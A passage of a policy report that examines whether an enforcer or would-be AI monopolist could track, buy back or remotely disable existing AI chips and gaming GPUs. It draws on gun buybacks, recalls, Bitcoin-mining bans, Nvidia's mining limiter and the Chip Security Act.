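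Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. In such cases, the manufacturer's records may lead only to an American address. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the US government require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. This rule would make future resales easier to follow, but it wouldn't reconstruct past sales that nobody recorded.

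Plan A expects to miss 1.5% of chips. The smuggled chips alone make up about 3% of the world's stock and far more than 1.5% of the chips in China. Whether Plan A's estimate covers the world or only China, the enforcer would have to locate most of the smuggled chips, as well as the legal ones, to find 98.5% of the total.

That might be possible with China's help. Selling these chips is legal in China, and in 2024 the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. The Chinese government could question the dealers and inspect the data centres that bought from them. The United States would have to trust the Chinese search, though. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might deliberately do a poor job of finding its own chips, so they would use foreign inspectors and intelligence to check. A monopolist trying to shut China out of advanced AI would not get China's help,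 so 98.5% looks too high in that case, at least for chips outside the monopolist's own territory.

### Why consumer devices are different

Manufacturers know roughly how many of each consumer device they have made, so an enforcer could estimate how many RTX 5090s exist. Finding out who has them is much harder. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to other companies, which build them into graphics cards and sell the cards to distributors and shops. Online sellers record a buyer's name and address, but a shop may record neither for a cash purchase, and even good sales records identify only the original buyer.

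Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules for AI chips to the way the United States regulates drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, and pharmacies enter every sale in a database. This works because pharmacies record each sale when it happens, so a government that started tracking graphics cards this way would still know almost nothing about the hundreds of millions that people already own.

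Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their study and leave open whether such hardware could be used to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. But they warn that if AI methods keep improving, these computers will eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough.

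Some consumer devices can be identified when they connect to a network. Mobile networks can see a phone's identification number, and Sony can tell which PlayStations connect to its online service. But phones and consoles are the least useful consumer devices for AI. A desktop computer with several good graphics cards is more useful, and its owner can easily avoid this kind of detection by keeping it offline.

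Without a list of owners, inspectors would have to search from house to house. The United States has about 130 million households. An inspector who visited 10 a day for 250 days a year would visit 2,500, so 52,000 inspectors would need a year to visit every home once. They would miss any card that its owner had lent to a friend or taken to work.

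## Could owners be made to hand hardware in or stop using it?

A government could probably get most owners to give up banned computer hardware, but a sizable minority would probably keep theirs. Australia collected between 40% and 80% of the guns it banned in 1996, and China still has about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining five years after banning it. A monopolist worried about the last few percent of the hardware would need to do much better than either country did.

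No state has tried to collect general-purpose computers. Chips in data centres would be easier to collect than gaming cards, because a government can order a few large owners to move them. Searching every home for gaming cards would take tens of thousands of inspectors, so an enforcer would depend on owners coming forward. The closest evidence of how many would do so comes from guns, recalled products and Bitcoin-mining machines.

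### Australia's gun buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), the scheme collected about 640,000 guns in a year and paid owners about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun. Running it cost another A$57 million.

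The share collected is much less certain, because nobody knew how many banned guns there were. In *Australia*, Reuter and Mouzos (2003) estimate that the buyback removed about 20% of all guns in the country and 40% to 80% of the banned types. Police in Tasmania thought owners there had handed in 90% of their banned guns, but the share may have been only 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby had more influence.

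Victoria has better figures because it already had a register, which listed 220,000 guns of the newly banned types. Owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of those had never been on the register:

210,000 × 0.8 = 168,000 registered guns handed in

168,000 ÷ 220,000 = 76%

So even where the state had the owners' names and paid market value, owners didn't hand in about a quarter of the guns. Some of these may have been legal, since farmers could keep certain types. But people also handed in 42,000 guns the state hadn't known about, so a buyback can work even if the register is incomplete.

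Researchers also disagree about how much the buyback reduced killings. Reuter and Mouzos expected only a small effect, because criminals had seldom used the types of gun that Australia bought. They describe a similar problem in American cities, where people sold the police old guns in obsolete calibres and very few of the pistols that young offenders preferred. A buyback of graphics cards would probably also attract the cards that matter least, starting with those that owners no longer use. If owners handed in 90% of the cards, the remaining 10% would include most of the cards owned by people determined to use them for AI.

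Some of the banned guns stayed hidden for decades. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018), a three-month amnesty in 2017 brought in almost 2,500 weapons of the kinds banned from 1996 onwards. The Australian Border Force cites an intelligence estimate that Australians still had more than 260,000 illicit guns of all kinds at the time.

New South Wales began another buyback in November 2026, after the Bondi Beach attack of the previous December. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in 8,946 more. Together, these are about 4% of the 274,000 guns that the new restrictions may affect, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026). It's too early to judge the scheme, especially as some owners may be waiting for the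 higher payments that start in 2027.

### Product recalls

Recalls involve ordinary consumer goods, and owners who ignore them break no law. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission measures a recall's success by its correction rate, the share of recalled items that the company refunds, replaces or repairs. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 recalls, but this figure includes items still in warehouses and shops, which companies can easily pull back.

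Consumers respond much less. Registria (2018), a company that sells product-registration services, used the commission's data to report a correction rate of 6% when companies announced a recall only by press release and 50% when they contacted buyers directly. Companies that have their customers' addresses may also sell more expensive products, so direct contact may not explain the whole gap. Low rates also partly reflect people throwing away cheap products, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) points out, but few people would throw away a $2,000 graphics card.

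Samsung did far better with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. It announced the first recall on 2 September 2016. About ten days later, an analytics firm found that owners were still using the phone almost exactly as much as before (Fortune, 2016). By early November they had returned about 85% of the phones, according to Weiss (2016), in *Samsung*, and by January they had returned over 96%.

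Owners had good reasons to return the Galaxy Note7. It was dangerous, they could get a refund or another phone, and American aviation authorities had banned it from aircraft. Samsung could also message each phone. It later used software to stop the remaining phones from charging, and mobile networks restricted them too. *FAA to Halt Galaxy Note7 Warnings Thanks to 96% Return Rate* (Zeman, 2017) quotes Samsung as crediting these restrictions for some of the returns.

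Few of these reasons would apply to a graphics card. It poses no danger to its owner, who may never take it out of the house, and an offline computer can't receive messages. Even the Note 7 recall left about 4% of the phones in circulation. The same percentage of the world's roughly 4 million high-end gaming cards would be 160,000.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The closest test of a ban on scattered computing began in June 2021, when China outlawed Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that repeatedly guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it first receives new bitcoins. Analysts measure the machines' computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

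The best data from that period come from the University of Cambridge. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). After the ban, the reported share fell to zero in July and August. In October, Mathis wrote that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China (2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner*).

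But the next data set put China's share at 22% in September 2021, the month after the last reported zero. The way Cambridge collects the data helps explain what went wrong. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power, shares out the winnings, and can see the internet address of each mining site that connects to it. Three or four pools add up their members' computing power by country and send Cambridge the totals, which cover 32% to 38% of all mining, according to Cambridge's description of its methods. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the network has the same geographical pattern.

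Miners can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country. The added delay normally discourages this because it costs them money, but a ban gives them a stronger reason to hide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that nobody could have found or built hidden sites on such a scale within a month. More likely, many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers during the summer and switched to local ones once they felt safer.

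| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% (misleading) | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The later estimates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the company combines pool data with data on mining-machine sales and the use of its firmware.

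The ban still had a large effect. The whole network's computing power, which analysts can estimate without knowing where miners are, fell from a peak of roughly 200 EH/s before the ban to 57 EH/s in late June 2021. If China had 46% of that peak, or about 90 EH/s, then the 30 EH/s reported for September was about a third of its earlier amount. The other two thirds had been shut down, moved abroad or kept hidden behind foreign servers.

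Since then, underground mining has grown. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates China's hashrate at about 115 EH/s, which is probably more than before the ban. Mining machines have become much more efficient, so this doesn't mean China has more of them. When the authorities closed sites in Xinjiang in December 2025, about 13% of the country's capacity went offline, but Philpot's update for the previous quarter concludes that the operators moved rather than stopped mining. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a glut of data centres in some provinces.

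A ban on private AI would in several ways be harder to enforce than a ban on Bitcoin mining. Mining machines run at full power day and night, and miners have to connect to the Bitcoin network to get paid. Someone using an AI model at home may run it for an hour a day and never connect to anything. A mining machine can only mine, so finding one is good evidence of an offence, while a gaming card might have been used only for games. But miners have an unusually strong motive to break the law, because their machines earn money every day. Most people with a gaming card would gain much less from defying an AI ban, so casual users might comply more readily than miners did.

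### Raids in Iran and Malaysia

Iran has tried for years to suppress unlicensed cryptocurrency mining, mainly because it strains the electricity grid. According to Fortune (2021), about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed in 2021, and the government used spies to look for machines hidden in homes and mosques. The state has since offered rewards for tips. On 2 December 2026, parliament approved one article of a bill that would let the authorities confiscate equipment and charge unlicensed miners two to four times the value of the energy they used, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей*, 2026).

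It is hard to say how well the raids work. Police seized 7,556 mining machines in four months of 2026, according to *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026). Cryptonewz's *Crypto Mining Blamed for Up to 20% of Iran's Power Imbalance* reports that an Iranian official had earlier put the number of unauthorised machines at over 900,000. He based this on a drop in electricity use during an internet outage, but the drop could have had many other causes. Philpot's figures suggest a total nearer 100,000, unless most of the machines were very old and slow. On these estimates, police seized between 1% and 8% of the machines.

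In Iran, air strikes reduced mining more than police raids did. After the United States and Israel bombed military and energy sites there in February 2026, mining fell from about 9 EH/s to 2, Philpot reports, because the grid could no longer support it. To use this method against gaming PCs, a monopolist would have to cut off their owners' electricity altogether.

Malaysia's raids on mining rigs give an idea of the labour needed to seize hardware. Its authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They were looking for people who steal electricity, which leaves evidence that investigators can trace. Seizing 400,000 gaming cards from homes with one or two each would take at least 200,000 successful raids.

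### What a graphics-card buyback would cost

Suppose a government, or several together, tried to buy all of the world's roughly 4 million high-end gaming cards. An average price of $2,000 is a reasonable assumption, since the RTX 5090 listed at $1,999 when it came out in 2025. Older cards sell for less, but shortages can push up the price of new ones.

4 million cards × $2,000 = $8 billion

| Compliance | Payments to owners | Cards left | Computing power left (H100-equivalents) |
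| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $5.6 billion | 1.2 million | 200,000 |
| 90% | $7.2 billion | 400,000 | 67,000 |
| 99% | $7.9 billion | 40,000 | 6,700 |

When Australia bought back guns, running costs and advertising added about a fifth to what it paid owners. With the same overhead, buying every card would cost $9.6 billion, as much as about 280,000 H100s at 2022 prices. A large government could easily afford that amount.

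If someone gathered the remaining 40,000 cards in one place, they could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about five weeks, going by the earlier estimate for stockpiled cards. But finding 40,000 people who are hiding their cards would be difficult, and the owners would more likely each run a model at home. A buyback reduces the number of people who can do this but doesn't stop those who keep their cards.

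The table also understates the cost of the last few percent. Raising compliance from 90% to 99% adds only $0.7 billion if everyone accepts $2,000, but the remaining holdouts would want more. Reuter and Mouzos report police data on five types of gun in New South Wales, four of which sold illegally for at least four times the legal price. If graphics cards followed the same pattern, an owner could get $8,000 from an illegal buyer. The government could raise its offer, but owners who expected a rise would wait for it.

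Sales of new cards would also have to stop. Otherwise, owners could sell their old cards to the government and use the money to buy better ones. A standing offer could even encourage people to buy cards, since they could always sell them to the government.

### Why owners comply

Fair payment seems to be necessary for high compliance, but it isn't enough. Australia used the same price list everywhere, yet estimated compliance ranged from 50% in some states to 90% in Tasmania.

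Public support may explain some of that difference. The massacre happened in Tasmania, and in a national survey 56% of people strongly favoured the new laws. A monopolist would have a harder case to make, because it would be asking people to give up their hardware so that it alone could have advanced AI. Some people might still be persuaded, since most accept that soldiers can have weapons that civilians can't. But an elected government acting after an AI disaster would probably persuade more people than a company protecting its lead.

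Severe penalties may persuade people who fear getting caught. In New South Wales, possessing a banned gun can bring up to 14 years in prison. For the lesser offence of having a gun without a licence, Reuter and Mouzos cite a study in which only 11 of 284 convictions led to prison time. Most offenders paid a fine, which averaged A$439. Someone hiding a graphics card would also be unlikely to get caught, so even a harsh penalty might not deter them much.

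A register of owners makes both payment and punishment more effective, because the authorities can write to owners and check who hasn't replied. No such register exists for graphics cards. The government could ask owners to register first and collect the cards later, but anyone who expected this would have a reason not to register.

People also comply more readily if they don't lose much. An Australian farmer who gave up a self-loading rifle could still buy a bolt-action one. A government could offer owners some cash plus a card that plays games just as well but has too little memory for large AI models. This would satisfy many gamers and video editors, so those still refusing would mostly be people who want the memory for AI. The government would need a supply of suitable cards, and the swap might cost more than the $2,000 payment.

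Banning AI software instead of the cards would let owners keep these other uses, but the police would have to prove what a card had run. An owner could keep the model on an encrypted drive and delete it in seconds. Such a ban could still discourage businesses, whose employees might report them.

### Without foreign governments

All of this assumes that the enforcer has authority over the owners. If a quarter of the world's high-end cards were in the monopolist's own country and 90% of their owners complied with a buyback, 100,000 cards would remain there and 3 million abroad. Even perfect compliance at home would remove only a quarter of the world's stock.

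A ban at home could also send hardware abroad. After China's ban, many miners moved their machines to other countries, and the network had almost recovered its earlier computing power by December 2021. Owners of graphics cards could also sell them to foreign dealers, and the cards are small enough that a single suitcase could hold several.

A monopolist could offer to buy cards abroad without any government's permission. At $2,000 each, 3 million cards would cost $6 billion. But the monopolist couldn't punish people who refused to sell, and its purchases would push up the price. A foreign government that wanted its own AI could ban the sales or buy the cards itself. A company or an AI system acting alone would face the same limits in every country, including its own, because it couldn't legally compel owners to sell.

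Persuading other governments to join is hard even when the aim is popular. New Zealand took part in the 1996 meeting on guns but didn't adopt the ban. In 2026, only two of Australia's eight states and territories joined the national buyback.

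## Could chips already sold be disabled or restricted remotely?

A maker can restrict a device after selling it, but only if the device goes online or the owner installs an update. Remote restrictions could therefore reach most phones, consoles and data-centre chips in ordinary commercial use. They would not affect hardware that someone deliberately keeps offline, which a monopolist has most reason to fear.

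An enforcer that could remotely disable every chip already sold would not need house searches or buybacks. But Nvidia says its chips have no off-switch, and the Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would not require the company to add one.

### How makers can reach a sold device

| Layer | What it could block | Does it need a connection? | If the owner refuses |
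| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed firmware | Anything the chip does, including starting up | Only to deliver the update | The old firmware keeps working |
| Driver | Particular programs or kinds of calculation | Only to deliver the update | The old driver keeps working, but new software may eventually need a newer one |
| Operating-system update | Programs and drivers, and on a phone even charging | Only to deliver the update | The old system keeps working without security fixes |
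| Online activation | The whole device, or a paid feature | Yes, at first use and sometimes again later | The device or feature doesn't work |
| Expiring licence | The whole device, or a paid feature | Only for renewal, and a file on a portable drive may be enough | The device or feature stops when the licence runs out |
| Licence terms | Uses that the contract forbids | No | The device keeps working, but the maker can sue |

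Firmware is the most powerful layer because it runs before anything else. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the chip runs only firmware whose signature it can verify with a matching public key. The public key can't be used to create signatures, so outsiders can't substitute their own firmware. But owners don't have to install the maker's latest version, because the signature on last year's firmware is still valid. Many chips also have rollback protection, which prevents a return to an older version, but only once the owner has installed the newer one.

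A driver is software that lets the operating system and other programs use a graphics card. Gamers update their drivers often because new games run better with them. Someone who uses a card to run one AI model doesn't need to update, since a model that works today will still work with the same driver in five years.

Online activation is common for phones. An iPhone has to contact Apple when its owner first sets it up, and again if the owner erases it. Graphics cards need no activation, but some of Nvidia's data-centre software checks for a licence. For example, its program for dividing one GPU among several virtual computers slows down if it can't obtain one.

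Contracts can also restrict what people do with their hardware. Since late 2017, the licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers has forbidden their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency work. The cards run just as fast there, so the rule mainly affects companies that worry about lawsuits.

### Features built in and features added later

A chip built with a licence requirement stops working unless its maker acts to keep it running. Almost all existing chips lack this requirement and keep working without any action by their owners, so an enforcer can't disable them just by having the maker withhold a licence.

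In 2024, James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls for AI, described how to add a licence requirement to existing chips. New firmware would disable a chip unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. The chip could receive licences offline, so data centres without an internet connection could comply. Petrie judged that a maker could add this within a year to chips with three common features: signature checks, rollback protection, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested the H100 had all three. Without hardware changes, the system would remain open to physical attacks, but Petrie thought these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

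The owner still has to install the new firmware once. Suppose the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, all did so, and 90% of the remaining capacity followed. For a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, that would leave:

50 million × 0.29 × 0.1 = 1.45 million H100-equivalents

This is about seven times what xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had in February 2025. The owners who refused would probably include anyone planning a covert project.

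A chipmaker can put some pressure on reluctant owners by refusing to sell them new chips, repair broken ones or provide technical support until they update. A cloud company that plans to expand every year would find this pressure hard to resist. It would matter less to someone who already had enough chips and was prepared to let them wear out.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one use of a consumer card while allowing the rest. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said that the driver, chip and firmware checked one another to prevent the limiter's removal.

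Nvidia caused the first failure itself within weeks, when it accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. It couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Makers of mining software then restored part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Fully defeating the limit took about 15 months, even though people earned money every day they got around it.

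Nvidia also did not try to restrict the cards it had already sold. When it extended the limit to the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 in May 2021, it applied the limit only to newly made cards and labelled them for buyers. To restrict the older cards, Nvidia would have needed their owners to install a driver that made the cards less valuable.

A limit on AI would be harder to design than one on Ethereum mining, which was a single procedure that every miner ran in the same way. AI models vary a lot and consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which has many other uses. Games also run AI models, such as Nvidia's DLSS, which uses a small one to sharpen graphics. A driver could flag models that use a lot of memory, but a 27-billion-parameter model takes only about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and some games use nearly as much.

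Still, 15 months is longer than the lag between the best AI models and those that run on a gaming card. A monopolist that needed only a temporary advantage might consider such a limit worthwhile if it could get the limit onto the cards.

### Samsung's updates to the Galaxy Note 7

During the 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7, Samsung restricted phones it had already sold by sending updates that capped charging, at first at 60% of the battery's capacity. That December, it announced an update that would stop American phones from charging at all. Mobile operators in several countries also blocked the phones from their networks.

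The American update depended on mobile networks to deliver it. Verizon initially refused because customers with no other phone might be unable to call for help over the holidays. It then agreed to send the update on 5 January 2017. Later that month, Verizon said that thousands of its customers were still using the phone, and it planned to redirect all their non-emergency outgoing calls to its customer service line.

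By then owners had returned over 96% of the roughly 3 million phones sold, so these measures were needed for only about 120,000 phones. They worked fairly well because a phone is of little use without a network, and because only one company made the software for every Note 7.

The owner of a gaming PC, by contrast, could keep one computer online for games and email and a second offline for AI, and no update would reach the second.

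A government that restricts chips remotely should expect the first restriction to work much better than the second, because the first would warn other owners. If it disabled a million graphics cards through a driver update, the owners of other cards would probably turn off automatic updates that day. Many would then miss fixes for unrelated security flaws.

### Location checks for data-centre chips

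Nvidia publicly rejects remote disabling. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip. A week later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He accepted optional software features, such as those for finding a lost phone, but objected to hardware controls that owners can't remove.

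Nvidia offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves and which could indicate the country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 and planned to offer location checks first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

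On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This is an example of a chip maker using future sales to get software onto chips it no longer owns.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

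maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, to show that the reply came from that chip. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network can also cause the delay.

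Such a system could show an enforcer which chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. That would still be useful, since it would have flagged, by serial number, the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia couldn't find at the cloud company Megaspeed. But the enforcer would have to investigate each unresponsive chip, and some would just be broken or switched off.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Faisal reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December the Act had not become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence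 bill every year for more than half a century.

In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed an amendment to the House defence bill that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The department could choose among site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that it still has the chips, timed location checks, and other methods that show smugglers haven't diverted them. It wouldn't have to require any change to the hardware. The final wording could still differ from this version.

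The Act excludes chips that makers don't design or market for data centres, so it doesn't cover gaming cards, consoles, laptops or phones. It also excludes every chip inside the United States, where about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is. Another 10% or so is in China, where American inspectors can't enforce it. For a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, that leaves about 9 million in other countries.

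Even among those 9 million, a chip must have a mechanism only when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would apparently not need one while it stays with the same owner, but would need one if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company. The Commerce Department could also check the location of chips that American companies have exported and keep a record of who uses them, but it would not have to do either.

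Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help verify a future treaty. She also criticises the timetable. An early version of the Act gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and stronger ones might now take about four years. An enforcer counting on the Act might have to wait until the end of 2030 for anything better than basic location checks. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need ten more full-time staff, which seems few for following up on missing chips around the world.

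It isn't settled how hard the tracking itself would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

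Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether the Act is a step towards an off-switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in response to Nvidia that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. That claim goes further than Huizenga's text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require them. The text also leaves the department's other powers over exports unchanged.

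Earlier drafts of the bill were more open to restrictions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a version that put off slowing chips remotely until after a feasibility study. A marked-up working draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), contains a line about studying ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Huizenga's text omits that line but would still let the department study other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

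Foster wants to go further, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked the proper export licence. He now intends to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would check that licence before the chip could connect. This is the current American proposal closest to what a monopolist would want, but it could reach an existing chip only if its owner accepted new firmware or tried to connect the chip.

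### Retrofits for chips in data centres

An enforcer that can enter a data centre could also put a server or a whole rack inside a secure enclosure, a sealed case with sensors that detect any attempt to open it. If the sensors detect an attempt, the electronics inside erase a secret key, and inspectors can no longer verify that the hardware is intact. The enclosure protects the equipment that restricts the chips but does not restrict them itself.

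That equipment could include a monitoring device on the cables between servers. The device could record samples of the traffic for inspectors to compare with the owner's declared work, or limit how fast the servers exchange data. If it capped each server at 1 gigabit a second, the 20-gigabyte training update from the earlier example would take 160 seconds, instead of 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. A model that fits on one server could still answer questions normally, because a 1,000-token answer is about 5 kilobytes of text.

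Such a cap would therefore hinder large training runs while allowing most inference. It would be less effective against training methods that need little communication, such as DiLoCo, so the device would also have to check the kind of data passing through. The cap couldn't prevent fine-tuning or small experiments inside a single server.

The most detailed design for controls of this kind is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described in three reports in 2025. It combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors an accelerator and can block work that breaks the agreed rules. Options for building it range from new firmware on existing security hardware to a custom chip placed directly in the path of the accelerator's data. The reports favour the custom chip because it lets the guarantee processor inspect and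 stop the data directly.

FlexHEG works best when manufacturers build it in. The third report, on international security, treats existing chips that lack it as a separate problem for any agreement meant to cover all AI hardware. An enforcer could retrofit such a chip, keep it at a site that inspectors watch, or take it out of use. MIRI's draft treaty lists retrofitted devices among the ways to check declared chips, along with cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors.

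All of these methods require physical access to the hardware, so the enforcer must already have found it. Retrofitting the known stock is manageable. About 20 million accelerators had shipped by late 2025, which would fill 2.5 million servers if each held eight. A team that retrofitted ten servers a day, 250 days a year, would complete 2,500, so 1,000 teams could finish in a year. Retrofits wouldn't affect chips missing from the inventory, but they would help an enforcer control what known owners do with their chips, and those owners hold most of the computing power.

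A monopolist would find it harder than a treaty body to get these devices into foreign data centres, because the monopolist would exempt its own chips and could change the devices' rules whenever it liked.

### An off-switch as a target

Nvidia objects to kill switches mainly because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them. If a switch worked on every chip, anyone who stole the key could shut down AI developers, as well as hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on those chips. Reber cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that was built to let the government listen in. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it.

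Criminals and armies have already attacked systems of this kind. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them across Europe. Operators lost remote contact with 5,800 German wind turbines. The same month, thieves stole data from Nvidia, including software-signing certificates that criminals then used to make malware look genuine. The thieves also demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining.

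A system for disabling chips remotely could also disable them by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them had to be repaired in person.

One reply from supporters of hardware controls is that the Chip Security Act calls for a way to locate chips, and someone who stole a location system couldn't use it to switch chips off. This is a good defence of the Act, but it doesn't help a monopolist that wants to disable chips.

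A second reply is that makers already have much of this power. A company that can sign new firmware for a chip can sign firmware that stops the chip from working, so attackers already have a reason to steal its signing key. An off-switch designed for enforcement would still add risk, because it would have to work immediately and without owners' consent, so they couldn't test it on a few machines first as they can with an ordinary update.

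Expiring licences would delay the effects of an attack or a mistake. If each licence lasted 30 days, a failure of the licensing office wouldn't stop any chips immediately, and engineers would have up to a month to fix it. But an enforcer would also have to wait up to a month for a disobedient owner's chips to stop.

Designers can also divide the key among several parties, so that no thief or government could use it alone. The FlexHEG reports propose a partial version of this, with open designs that rival states could inspect and rules that change only through signed updates. This might reassure treaty members. A monopolist could divide the key among its own offices, but if it gave other governments a share, it would need their permission to enforce its monopoly.

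The monopolist's own data centres would probably contain the same types of chips as everyone else's. If the off-switch covered them, anyone who stole control of it could shut down the monopolist's AI along with its competitors'. If it didn't, foreign buyers would know that the switch existed only for them, and would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead.

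## Does the problem shrink or grow with time?

Existing hardware becomes less of an obstacle each year for a monopolist that only has to stay ahead, but more of one for a monopolist that has to keep everyone else below a fixed level of capability. Probably 3% to 9% of AI chips fail each year, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. Unless AI research nearly stops, the remaining chips can therefore become more dangerous even as their number shrinks.

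### How fast chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in GPU memory another 72:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

This counts interruptions rather than dead chips, although SpaceDaily describes it as the chips' annual failure rate. Many GPUs work again after a reset, and one bad machine can interrupt a run several times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs in which seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors.

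That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and GPU processors or their memory caused 30% of these. If each server held eight GPUs, that comes to about 3% of GPUs a year. But Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which would imply nearly 9% a year if GPUs caused the same share. Rates also change a lot over time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that the rate on one cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

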